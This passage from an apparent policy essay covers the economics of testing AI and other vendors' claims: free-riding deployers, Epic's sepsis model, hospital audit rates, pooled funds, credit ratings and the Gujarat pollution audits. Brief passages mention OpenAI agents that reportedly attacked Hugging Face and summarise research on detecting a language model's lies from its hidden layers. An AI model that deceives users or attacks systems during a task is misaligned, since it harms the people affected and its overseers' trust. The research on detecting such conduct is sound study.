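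A customer may also pay for a test intending to keep the result to itself. Suppose a recruitment-software firm could win $450,000 worth of business by switching to a better model while its competitors keep using one that misreads CVs. It will spend $400,000 on a test and tell nobody the result, because publishing would wipe out the advantage. If two competitors do the same, the three firms will spend $1.2 million to learn the same thing. The industry would then do plenty of testing, contrary to what the free-rider argument implies, but because none of the results would be published, applicants whose CVs go through a fourth firm's software would be no better off.

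Fear of the provider can keep a customer from paying for a challenge. The bank that would net $100,000 from a challenge might think there is a one-in-ten chance that the provider ends its contract in response, and that replacing the model would cost $1.5 million. The expected loss of $150,000 exceeds the gain, so the bank doesn't challenge. Farrell and Merges made a related point about patent holders, who can discourage challenges by punishing challengers who fail, and Patent Progress notes that firms asserting patents often offer better deals to companies that settle early. An AI provider might have as much reason to punish a challenger who succeeds. But dropping a bank costs the provider revenue, so the threat is more believable against small customers, who wouldn't have paid for a test anyway. The threat is weakest when a customer can switch models within a week.

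### When the provider is the free-rider

Free-riding also occurs between a provider and the companies that build on its model, called downstream providers. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025; published in PNAS in 2026), Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari study what happens when the law requires a minimum level of safety only from downstream providers. In their basic mathematical model, the provider first brings a product to some level of safety, and a downstream provider then raises it further. The two share the revenue, which grows with the final level of safety. Each company's cost rises with the square of the improvement it makes.

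With the simplest numbers and an equal split of revenue, each company contributes 0.25 to safety and the product reaches 0.50. If a regulator then requires the downstream provider to deliver at least 0.49, which is below the existing level, safety falls to 0.49. The provider cuts its own contribution to zero because it knows the downstream provider must reach the minimum anyway. The downstream provider contributes the full 0.49 because it still makes a small profit and would make none by pulling out. The provider's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.245, and the downstream provider's drops from 0.19 to 0.005. When Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over the revenue instead, safety again ends up at 0.49, with the provider taking about 88% of the revenue and the downstream provider just breaking even.

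Safety can fall by more than 0.01. With an equal split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to that floor, so a badly placed one could reduce safety by a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that, given costs of this shape, such a floor exists for every split in which both companies get a share. They also find that if the law requires 0.5 from the provider and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they would without regulation, because each can count on the other to do its part.

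In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the downstream-only rule to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while asking nothing of their suppliers. The article notes that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. Whether real providers cut back in this way remains an empirical question.

The 200 deployers free-ride on one another, each leaving the others to pay for checking the provider's safety claim, and they would do this even if no law required any safety work. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the provider instead free-rides on safety work that the law requires of the other company. Both companies know exactly how safe the product is, so there is no false claim to expose. A minimum standard for both companies would get more safety work done, but somebody would still have to pay to check whether the provider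 had met it. A duty on downstream providers could help a little with that cost, since a company that has to test its finished product anyway has already paid for part of a challenge.

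## Testing a vendor's claim alone: the case of hospitals

A customer testing a claim alone can always question the product, but some claims take more than that to check. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much three resources help an outside tester: access to the model's inner workings, data (how many answers the tester can collect) and computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the resources each one had. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and a customer ordinarily sees only the last layer's output. An auditor with inside access can also read the numbers in the hidden layers before it.

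Inside access hardly mattered for checking fairness. The auditor had to estimate how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups, as an employer might ask whether recruitment software favours men. Goyal and colleagues built 1,650 small models and gave the auditor between 4 and 100 answers at a time. On a scale where 1 means that the model approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other, extra answers cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest auditors, while inside access cut it by 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so the answers contain what the auditor needs. An employer could check such a claim using only CVs, but if the software shortlists about half of all applicants, measuring the difference to within five percentage points takes roughly 770 CVs from each group.

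Access mattered most for catching a dishonest developer, one who answers a query with the model's response to some other input. Goyal and colleagues scored these auditors by area under the curve (AUC), the chance that an auditor rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Auditors that saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 0.5 however many they collected. Adding the raw scores behind the predictions and the model's hidden layers raised the average to about 0.7. A customer who tests a product in daily use is less vulnerable to this trick than an official auditor, because the developer would have to fake the answers the customer is paying for.

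In a test on four language models, the auditor had to tell lies from honest replies. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, it reached an AUC of 0.90. Access to one hidden layer raised that to 0.98, and even with only 100 transcripts the auditor reached 0.92. Further layers added almost nothing, so a provider worried about trade secrets could give an auditor much of what it needs by opening one layer. But auditors trained on one kind of lie did much worse on others, with the average AUC falling from 0.99 to 0.67.

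The exact figures probably won't hold for commercial products, since the fairness and manipulation tasks used tiny models with five inputs each. The ranking of resources is easier to believe because each task has an obvious reason for it. Computing power constrained the auditors least, since their largest auditing network had about 200,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), which a laptop can handle. Reading the hidden layers of a 70-billion-parameter language model requires much more hardware, because somebody has to run the model, and at the usual precision it fills about 140 gigabytes of memory.

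None of this helps much with claims about process, which can only be checked against the provider's records. Even investigators the provider invites may see little of those records. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

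A hospital is much better placed to check a model's predictions about its own patients, as long as its contract allows testing, because it has the model's scores and records of which patients later fell ill.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the software that many American hospitals use to keep patient records. In 2018 it released a model that uses those records to score each patient's risk of sepsis so that staff can start treatment early, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the model on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters (hospital stays or emergency visits) at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

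Epic told customers that its sepsis model had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. This is the chance that a random patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient who doesn't. AUC measures how well the model ranks patients, but it doesn't determine what score should trigger an alert.

In 2021 researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published their own test. They identified which of 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults from December 2018 to October 2019 involved sepsis, and compared the results with the scores the model had given at the time. The AUC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, and at an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It still raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. Only 12% of those alerts were right, so staff would have had to examine eight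 patients to find one with sepsis. An alert could have helped in only 183 cases, in which the model flagged a septic patient whom doctors had not already given timely antibiotics.

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency, funded the test, according to its article *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. One customer ran the test, but taxpayers supported it, and hundreds of other hospitals got the result without paying. The testers were also academics, who have reasons to publish that a purchasing department lacks.

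The study didn't quite prove Epic's figure false. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and left out scores produced after doctors had acted. Singh said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Epic's figure may have been accurate under its own definitions but of little use to a doctor. The dispute over Workado's detector was of the same sort.

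A second Michigan study tested how well the model predicted sepsis before doctors suspected it. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when the researchers used only data from before a septic patient had received any treatment or medical test. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed them could raise the score that was supposed to warn the doctor.

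Whether Michigan was unusual took longer to settle. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined the published tests of several Epic models. Three studies of the first sepsis model, covering 922,754 encounters, gave a pooled AUC of 0.65. Heterogeneity was 99.7%, which means that nearly all the variation in the results came from real differences between the sites rather than chance. In samples this large, even modest differences between hospitals give a high percentage, so the range of results is more informative. AUC ran from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72, and no result reached the bottom of Epic's range.

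The evidence is also narrow despite covering 922,754 encounters. Nine of the 11 results come from a single hospital network and the other two from Michigan. Epic also did not overstate the performance of every model. Its index for spotting patients whose condition is getting worse had a pooled AUC of 0.79, against 0.80 in Epic's own tests, while its end-of-life model had an AUC of 0.76, against a reported 0.89.

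### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It learns from a clinical definition of sepsis, and each health system can train it on its own past patients.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's updated model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, again including Michigan. The AUC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. The old version, running in the background on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. Epic's own figures for the new version were 0.83 to 0.86, so this time outsiders broadly confirmed the vendor's claim.

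Most alerts were still false. Wong and colleagues set each site's threshold so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases, and between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. This share, the positive predictive value, is low partly because sepsis is rare. At MetroHealth, which had the best AUC of the four sites, about 18 of every 1,000 encounters analysed involved sepsis. The model would flag 11 of these, along with about 40 patients without sepsis.

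The AUC also leaves out some of the patients who most needed a warning. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, which removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Doctors could see the new model's alerts during the study too. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced which patients the doctors tested and treated for sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate.

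Public criticism such as the Michigan study probably helped lead Epic to fix its product, but the evidence can't show that Epic would have kept the old model without it. The new version came out the year after the study, and Wong and colleagues write that it "addressed prior methodological concerns". Neither they nor Patel and colleagues report Epic's own reasons, and Epic may have had others. Patel and colleagues mention that several other Epic models now have a second version, which suggests that Epic was updating its models generally. The data behind the original were also about seven years old by 2021.

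Publication didn't get every customer to act. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version, while 95 used the second. Switching takes work, because Epic recommends training the new version on at least 35,000 local patient encounters. A large hospital collects that many in months. Two very small hospitals in a Massachusetts group had 11,215 between them in five and a half months, and at that rate one of them alone would need almost three years to reach 35,000.

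### Which hospitals test

That Massachusetts group, Mass General Brigham, tested the second version before letting doctors use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. The group trained the model on about 250,000 past encounters, then had it score new patients without showing clinicians the scores. After 198,494 encounters, the researchers compared the scores with what had happened to the patients. A silent test like this puts no patient at risk from a bad alert, but it needs people who can extract the records, define sepsis in code and analyse the results.

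Of the 2,425 hospitals that answered a 2023 survey, about 65% used predictive models. Among those users, 61% had tested their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, meaning systematically worse results for some groups of patients. These figures come from a study in the journal *Health Affairs*, summarised in the University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a US government report by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), puts the 2024 figures much higher, at 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias.

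Most of that apparent jump comes from how the answers were grouped. The survey asked hospitals what share of their models they had evaluated on their own or their health system's data, with answers from "all" down to "none". The 82% and 74% include hospitals that had tested only a few of their models. The *Health Affairs* figures nearly match the government's same-year figures for hospitals that had tested most or all of their models, so they appear to count only that group.

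| Share of hospitals using predictive models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested at least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested most or all models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Tested most or all models for bias | 44% | 57% |

So the share of hospitals that test at all barely changed, while those that test became more thorough. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports 66% and 53% for most or all models, using the same 2024 survey with a slightly broader group of model users. Hospitals reported these figures themselves, usually through the head of information technology, and about half of the hospitals didn't respond. A hospital could count a quick look at some alerts as an evaluation.

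Independent hospitals are the least likely to test their predictive models. In 2024, 41% of those using such models had tested most or all of them for accuracy and 31% for bias, compared with 76% and 62% of hospitals in larger systems. The gap in accuracy testing has grown since 2023, with the share rising ten points among system members and falling three among independent hospitals. Government-owned and rural hospitals also lag, as do "critical access" hospitals, which have fewer than 25 beds and are far from any other hospital. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, testing is more common among hospitals with higher profit margins and those that build their own models. Hospitals that buy finished models are therefore less likely to test them, though they have more reason to doubt them than hospitals that build their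 own.

The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists several reasons the *Health Affairs* researchers suggest for not testing, including cost, a lack of technical skill, no financial incentive and a belief that nobody requires it. Small hospitals lack somebody to do the analysis, but a shortage of patients is probably less of an obstacle than it seems. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 102 sepsis cases between them, enough to estimate the AUC to within about 0.03. For a weaker model the margin would be nearer 0.06, still small enough to tell an AUC of 0.63 from one of 0.76.

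### Whether one hospital's result helps another

It is risky for a hospital without an analyst to rely on Michigan's findings, because the same model can perform differently at different hospitals. In the study that supplied most of Patel and colleagues' data, nine hospitals in the same network used the same model, yet the AUC was 0.54 at one and 0.72 at two others. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, perhaps because sepsis is harder to pick out in people who are already very sick. The researchers thought such models might be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients.

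A small community hospital that switched the model off because of Michigan's AUC of 0.63 could therefore have made a mistake. In the later comparison by Wong and colleagues, the old version reached 0.84 at one of the four health systems, above the top of Epic's original range. They used a different definition of sepsis, so the figures are hard to compare directly, but this is another reason for a hospital not to rely on a figure measured elsewhere. Dutta and colleagues scored one model on one set of patients under three accepted definitions and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94.

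Alert thresholds also transfer badly between hospital systems. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed to raise an alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients. Every hospital system can also train the second version on its own records, so two customers of the same vendor may no longer be running quite the same model.

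Differences between sites limit free-riding. In the example of the 200 deployers, one test answered the question for everyone, so each had good reason to wait. A hospital that waits for another's sepsis study gets only a rough idea of how the model will perform on its own wards, so it still has to run its own test. This may be why so many hospitals say they test, although the free-rider argument implies that few would. But 200 hospitals that each need a local answer have to pay for 200 tests, even if each test is smaller than the one they would have shared.

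The results also tend to stay private. Among the hospitals in the government survey that use Epic, the market-leading record system, about 850 appear to have tested most or all of their predictive models. Patel and colleagues searched for published tests of any Epic model from January 2018 to August 2025 and found 22 studies covering 34 sites. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because some of the 850 will have tested other companies' models or relied on a test by their parent system. Even so, most of what hospitals have learned about these products has evidently not reached other hospitals. An independent hospital with no analyst is unlikely to find a published result from a hospital like itself, because the published tests come mostly from large academic systems.

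Hospitals in the same health system may be able to share results. Mass General Brigham trained one model for the whole group, and its AUC under the definition used for training was 0.88 at the academic centres, 0.90 at the community hospitals and 0.89 at the two smallest. These figures varied much less than the nine-hospital network's results with the old version. However, this is only one group, and the same model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.89 under the CDC's definition.

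Some findings carry over in full to other customers. Epic used billing codes and antibiotic orders to build the first version, which concerned every hospital using that version, whatever its patients were like. The same goes for claims about a provider's process, such as whether it ran the safety tests it described. A reproducible example of a chatbot doing something its maker said it could not do is also good evidence for anyone using the same version with the same filters. Accuracy figures carry over only to the extent that customers' material is similar.

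A vendor's broad claim can be wrong at every hospital even when results vary from one hospital to another. Eleven results below 0.76 were enough to show that hospitals couldn't rely on Epic's original range, but a twelfth hospital couldn't use them to predict its own result.

Hospitals can reuse each other's methods more easily than each other's results. Dutta and colleagues reused the Michigan researchers' 2024 procedure for separating the information a sepsis model adds from what doctors already suspected. A hospital that copies the procedure still needs its own records and someone to analyse them, but it doesn't have to discover for itself that a sepsis model can appear accurate by reflecting doctors' suspicions.

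## Pooling money for independent testing

A hospital that can't afford its own analyst could share one with others, and the 200 deployers who doubt their provider's accuracy claim could split the $400,000 cost of a test. Whoever sets up such a fund has to decide who pays in, who holds the money, who picks the tester and who sees the result.

Those who rely on a test result can pay for it (user-pays), or the company being tested can (vendor-pays). Money can also come from insurers, donors, taxpayers or a levy, a compulsory fee that a whole industry pays into a common fund. Most of the examples in this table come from Kalkar et al. and Brundage et al.

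| Who pays | Example | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who choose to join | Clothing brands fund the International Accord, which works to make garment factories safer, through fees on a sliding scale | Brands can stay out |
| The company under scrutiny | Meta put $130 million, about $22 million a year for six years, into a trust for the Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions about users' posts | The board depends on Meta to refill the trust |
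| A whole industry, through a levy | Listed US companies and brokers fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises auditors | It takes a law to collect the money |
| Insurers | American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars | Insurers care mostly about losses they cover |
| Donors | Donations help fund METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models | Donors choose the topics and can leave |
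| Taxpayers | The UK AI Security Institute receives £66 million a year | A new government can cut the budget |

Placing a critic's funding with a third party protects the critic only until the money runs out. The trust for Meta's Oversight Board holds the members' contracts, and separate trustees have to agree before anyone ends one. Meta therefore can't dismiss a member for an awkward decision, but it can decline to add more money to the trust.

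A company can pay for a test without choosing the tester. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, can order a review of a financial firm by an outside expert. The firm pays even when the regulator appoints the expert.

Who sees the results affects who will pay for the testing. If only members of the deployers' fund see its findings, customers have a reason to join, but a supplier whose invoice the model misread has no access to them.

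### Pledges that bind only if enough others join

An assurance contract is a pledge that takes effect only if enough other people make it too, as on crowdfunding sites. Suppose an organiser asks each deployer for $4,000 and runs the test only if at least 100 of the 200 sign. Nobody pays if fewer sign, so deployers needn't fear wasting their money. If exactly 99 others sign, a deployer that joins them makes the test happen and gains $6,000, because the exposure is worth $10,000 to it. But if 100 others have already signed, the test will happen anyway and the deployer saves $4,000 by staying out, so it is still tempted to free-ride.

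The organiser could remove that temptation by charging each deployer $2,000 and requiring all 200 to sign, so that any refusal stops the test. But the test would then also stop if one deployer's legal department neglected to sign. If each deployer signs with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, the chance that all 200 do is about 13%. The provider could also stop the test by offering a single deployer a discount worth more than the $8,000 that deployer stood to gain. If only 100 had to sign, the provider would have to keep 101 deployers from signing.

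An assurance contract can also fail because potential signers expect it to. A deployer that thinks few others will sign sees no benefit in signing, so it may ignore the offer. *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts*, a 1998 paper by the economist Alexander Tabarrok, proposes that the organiser pay a bonus to everyone who signed if the fund misses its target.

If all 200 deployers must sign and the bonus is $100, a deployer that signs gets $100 if anybody else refuses and $8,000 if nobody does, while one that doesn't sign gets nothing either way. Signing is therefore the better choice whatever the others do, which economists call a dominant strategy. With a threshold of 100, the bonus still prevents the outcome in which nobody signs, because anyone who expects the fund to fail can sign and collect $100. But a deployer can still gain by staying out if it expects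 the fund to succeed without it. The stable outcome is that exactly 100 sign, and the contract doesn't determine which 100.

Somebody also has to risk the bonus money. If 99 deployers sign when 100 are needed, the organiser owes them $9,900 in bonuses and no test takes place. By charging each deployer $4,200 instead of $4,000, the organiser could earn $20,000 from each fund that succeeds. That would be enough to break even if one fund in three succeeded and every failed fund fell just one deployer short.

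Neither kind of contract helps much when customers are unsure that the claim is false. A deployer asked for $4,000 pays twice its equal share, so it gains only if the chance of exposing a false claim is above 40%. The group as a whole gains if the chance is above 20%. At 30%, the test is worth running, but the half-membership fund won't get enough signatures.

### How credit ratings went from user-pays to vendor-pays

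Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, which are loans that investors can trade. According to Cole and Cooley (2023), in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, John Moody began rating corporate bonds in 1909, and the firms that became Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch followed between 1916 and 1924. All sold their ratings to investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) reports that S&P switched to charging issuers, the companies that borrow by selling bonds, in 1974, four years after Moody's.

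Photocopying is a common explanation for the switch, but it evidently didn't make subscriptions impossible. On this account, the agencies feared that too few people would buy ratings manuals once investors could copy a friend's for a few cents. The timing roughly fits, since cheap copying spread during the 1960s. But S&P went on charging investors for four years after its main competitor had stopped, and the economist Lawrence White told the US Senate in 2009 that three smaller American agencies still did so.

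There are several other explanations for the switch to issuer-paid ratings. Cole and Cooley mention that more companies wanted to borrow on the bond market, and that small and new ones struggled to get a rating unless they paid for it. The railway company Penn Central also went bankrupt at about that time, which may have made investors nervous and issuers more willing to pay for proof that they were sound.

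Issuers also had little choice about being rated. From 1936, US banks could not hold a bond unless at least two agencies had rated it investment grade, meaning fairly safe. White (2010), in *Markets*, traces the big agencies' central position to such rules. The 1936 rule was more than 30 years old when Moody's switched to charging issuers, so it is a better explanation of why the agencies could charge them than of when they started. Photocopying probably gave the agencies a reason to stop relying on investors, while regulation and nervous investors made issuers a promising source of income. The causes are very hard to separate because only two big agencies switched, and they did so close together.

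In Cole and Cooley's model of when each way of paying for ratings is efficient, each investor is too small to buy a rating for its own use. A mutual fund can solve this by paying for information about a company, buying all of its securities and reselling them to investors at prices that reflect what it learned. The fund keeps the whole benefit, so it buys as much information as investors collectively want. If it can buy only some of the securities and everyone can see what it learned, outsiders get part of the benefit for free and the fund buys too little information. Having users pay therefore works if those who pay capture the gains. A fund for the deployers would have to capture at least a fifth of the $2 million benefit to cover its $400,000 cost.

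Having the issuer pay works just as well in the model, provided that the issuer must publish whatever the agency finds. If issuers can hide bad ratings, they buy too many in the hope of getting a good one, and investors see a biased selection. Customers would get a similarly biased picture if an AI provider commissioned three evaluations and published only the best.

Cole and Cooley also argue that regulators' reliance on ratings probably distorted ratings more than the choice of who paid for them. This conclusion favors the rating agencies, and Cooley once sat on the board of managers of S&P's financial services business, but the result about disclosure doesn't depend on this argument.

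### Did charging issuers make ratings worse?

Moody's began charging issuers before S&P did, so researchers could compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012), Jiang and colleagues found that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while S&P still charged investors. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds on which S&P could expect higher fees or whose issuers were less creditworthy. These are the bonds on which an agency has the most to gain from pleasing the issuer.

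Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those paid by investors. Issuers may have shared more information with an agency they were paying, which would matter most for doubtful borrowers. So the switch to issuer payment may have made the agencies both more lenient and better informed.

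The serious failure came more than 30 years later, mostly in a different product. Coffee (2010), in *Ratings Reform*, cites an estimate that 36% of one type of security built from pools of American loans had defaulted by July 2008, while ratings of ordinary corporate bonds had no comparable problem. He notes that when the agencies mainly rated corporate bonds, no client accounted for even 1% of their business. In mortgage securities, six banks controlled over half the market in 2007 and could credibly threaten to switch agencies. Competition seems to have made this worse. Coffee cites research that found ratings became more generous as Fitch's share of US ratings grew from 20% in 2000 to 45% in 2006.

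AI evaluation looks more like the mortgage market. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so an evaluator that offends one of them may lose a large part of its income.

Charging investors for ratings also creates bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports evidence that raters paid by investors lean towards what their clients want, although less so when the rated company's investors are sophisticated. An investor who already owns a bond doesn't want it downgraded. Likewise, a deployer that has just spent a year installing a model may hope the test finds no problems.

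Coffee doubts that a subscription system would arise without government help, because ratings are a public good. For complex securities he considers a compromise in which the issuer pays for the first rating but investors choose the agency.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by a certified auditor, whom the factories hired themselves. In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a system in which factories no longer chose or paid their auditors (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

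A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories that hired their own auditors reported paying an average of about 24,000 (roughly $480) per audit. At that price, some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues left 240 under the old rules and put 233, chosen at random, under new ones:

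- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. The money came from the study's own budget, so neither the plants nor the regulator paid.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These were called back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

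Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked some of the plants under the old rules. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of those plants as within the legal limit, including 73% only just within it. The back-checks found that 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

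The plants also became cleaner. Six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the drop was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. Extreme readings at a few plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, it fell to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

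The experiment shows that random assignment, central payment, higher fees and back-checks together made auditors more honest. It can't show how much each contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all four. Duflo and colleagues think some of them would do little alone. For example, paying auditors from a central fund wouldn't help much if plants could still choose a lenient one.

There is some separate evidence about the accuracy bonus. When it began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The researchers didn't assign the bonus at random, so something else that changed that January could have contributed. The evidence on back-checks is weaker still. Auditors who had recently been back-checked reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that someone might check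 those reports too.

Honest reports probably reduced pollution because plants feared the regulator, which had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for the organisation that funded part of the work, gives early results from a second experiment that more than doubled government inspections. Plants received more warnings but not significantly more of the costly penalties, and their pollution didn't fall significantly.

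The new audits cost about $400 more per plant each year, and the back-checks another $180. Duflo and colleagues put the value of the reduced pollution at about $7,275 per plant, but call the estimate tentative and say they can't rule out a net benefit of zero.

A fund for AI testing could fairly easily copy the back-checks for numerical claims, such as the share of invoices read correctly, by having a second tester rerun a fifth of the cases. Checking a claim that a model resists misuse would be harder, because two competent testers can try different attacks and honestly disagree. A bonus for matching the second tester might then reward conventional testing over finding something new. Random assignment also works best with many testers, and Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year.

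### How AI evaluators are funded

According to Brundage and colleagues, a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies funds most organisations that assess the most advanced models. They estimate that these organisations employed only a few hundred full-time specialists at the start of 2026. METR had 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff.

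An evaluator funded by donations or taxes still needs the provider's cooperation. As Brundage and colleagues point out, access to the next model depends on staying on good terms with the company, so an evaluator may feel pressure to avoid embarrassing findings even if the company pays it nothing. A pooled fund can't remove that pressure unless someone also guarantees access.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic then set up an evaluation practice with the consultancy Accenture. Kalkar and colleagues do not welcome the arrangement's dependence on company goodwill or the publishing disputes that soon followed.

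Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the audited company:

- insurers could pay;
- a regulator could run a common fund;
- businesses that use AI in high-stakes or regulated work could pay;
- an industry body or independent organisation could collect a levy;
- a hybrid could combine some of these.

Brundage and colleagues single out insurers and regulators. An insurer that underestimates a risk pays for the mistake, so it wants an accurate estimate. This holds only if its policies cover AI, and they note that some insurers have asked governments for permission to exclude it. An insurer that excludes losses from misread invoices has no reason to fund a test of invoice reading.

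Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one model, because there is little evidence about how well the alternatives work (the Gujarat experiment is one of the few direct tests). They do suggest that even a small levy could pay for much more auditing. For example, a 0.1% levy on an industry with $100 billion in yearly revenue would raise $100 million, more than the UK institute receives.

### A levy with an independent fund administrator

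Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory levy to pay for independent verification organisations. A government or other authority would license or designate these organisations to check whether AI systems meet stated requirements. AI companies would pay in advance, and those whose systems need more verification work would pay more. As the market grows, organisations that use AI would contribute too.

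One body would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs, and a separately governed fund administrator would collect the fees, assign the evaluators and pay them. A company could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't pick a replacement. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among bids that were technically good enough. It would pay for each agreed stage of work once completed, whatever the result. Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid extra pay for finding more failures. The ban would still allow a bonus like Gujarat's, which rewarded readings that agreed with a second measurement, whether they were high or low.

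The fund would keep a reserve for repeat tests and investigations after incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block its use. This reserve is the closest the proposal comes to a back-check. The budget would also support new evaluators and shared testing methods, which a company buying one evaluation has little reason to fund.

The evaluated company and the body overseeing the IVOs would see the full report. A deployer would see findings about its own use of the system, and the public would get a short statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits. This would protect trade secrets but leave outsiders with little evidence for contesting the public statement.

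Kalkar and colleagues cite the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) as a precedent. Congress created it in 2002 after accounting scandals such as Enron's. Listed companies and brokers must pay its fees, and it can take legal action against those that don't. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves its budget. The PCAOB is good evidence that a government can make an industry pay for oversight.

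But the PCAOB's levy pays for supervising auditors, while each listed company still chooses and pays the auditor who checks its accounts. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. Kalkar and colleagues also cite as a precedent the fees drug companies pay for the US Food and Drug Administration to review their clinical trials, but the companies run those trials themselves. A fund that also chose and paid the AI testers would go further than either arrangement, and the closest test of that idea is the Gujarat experiment.

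### What three state laws require

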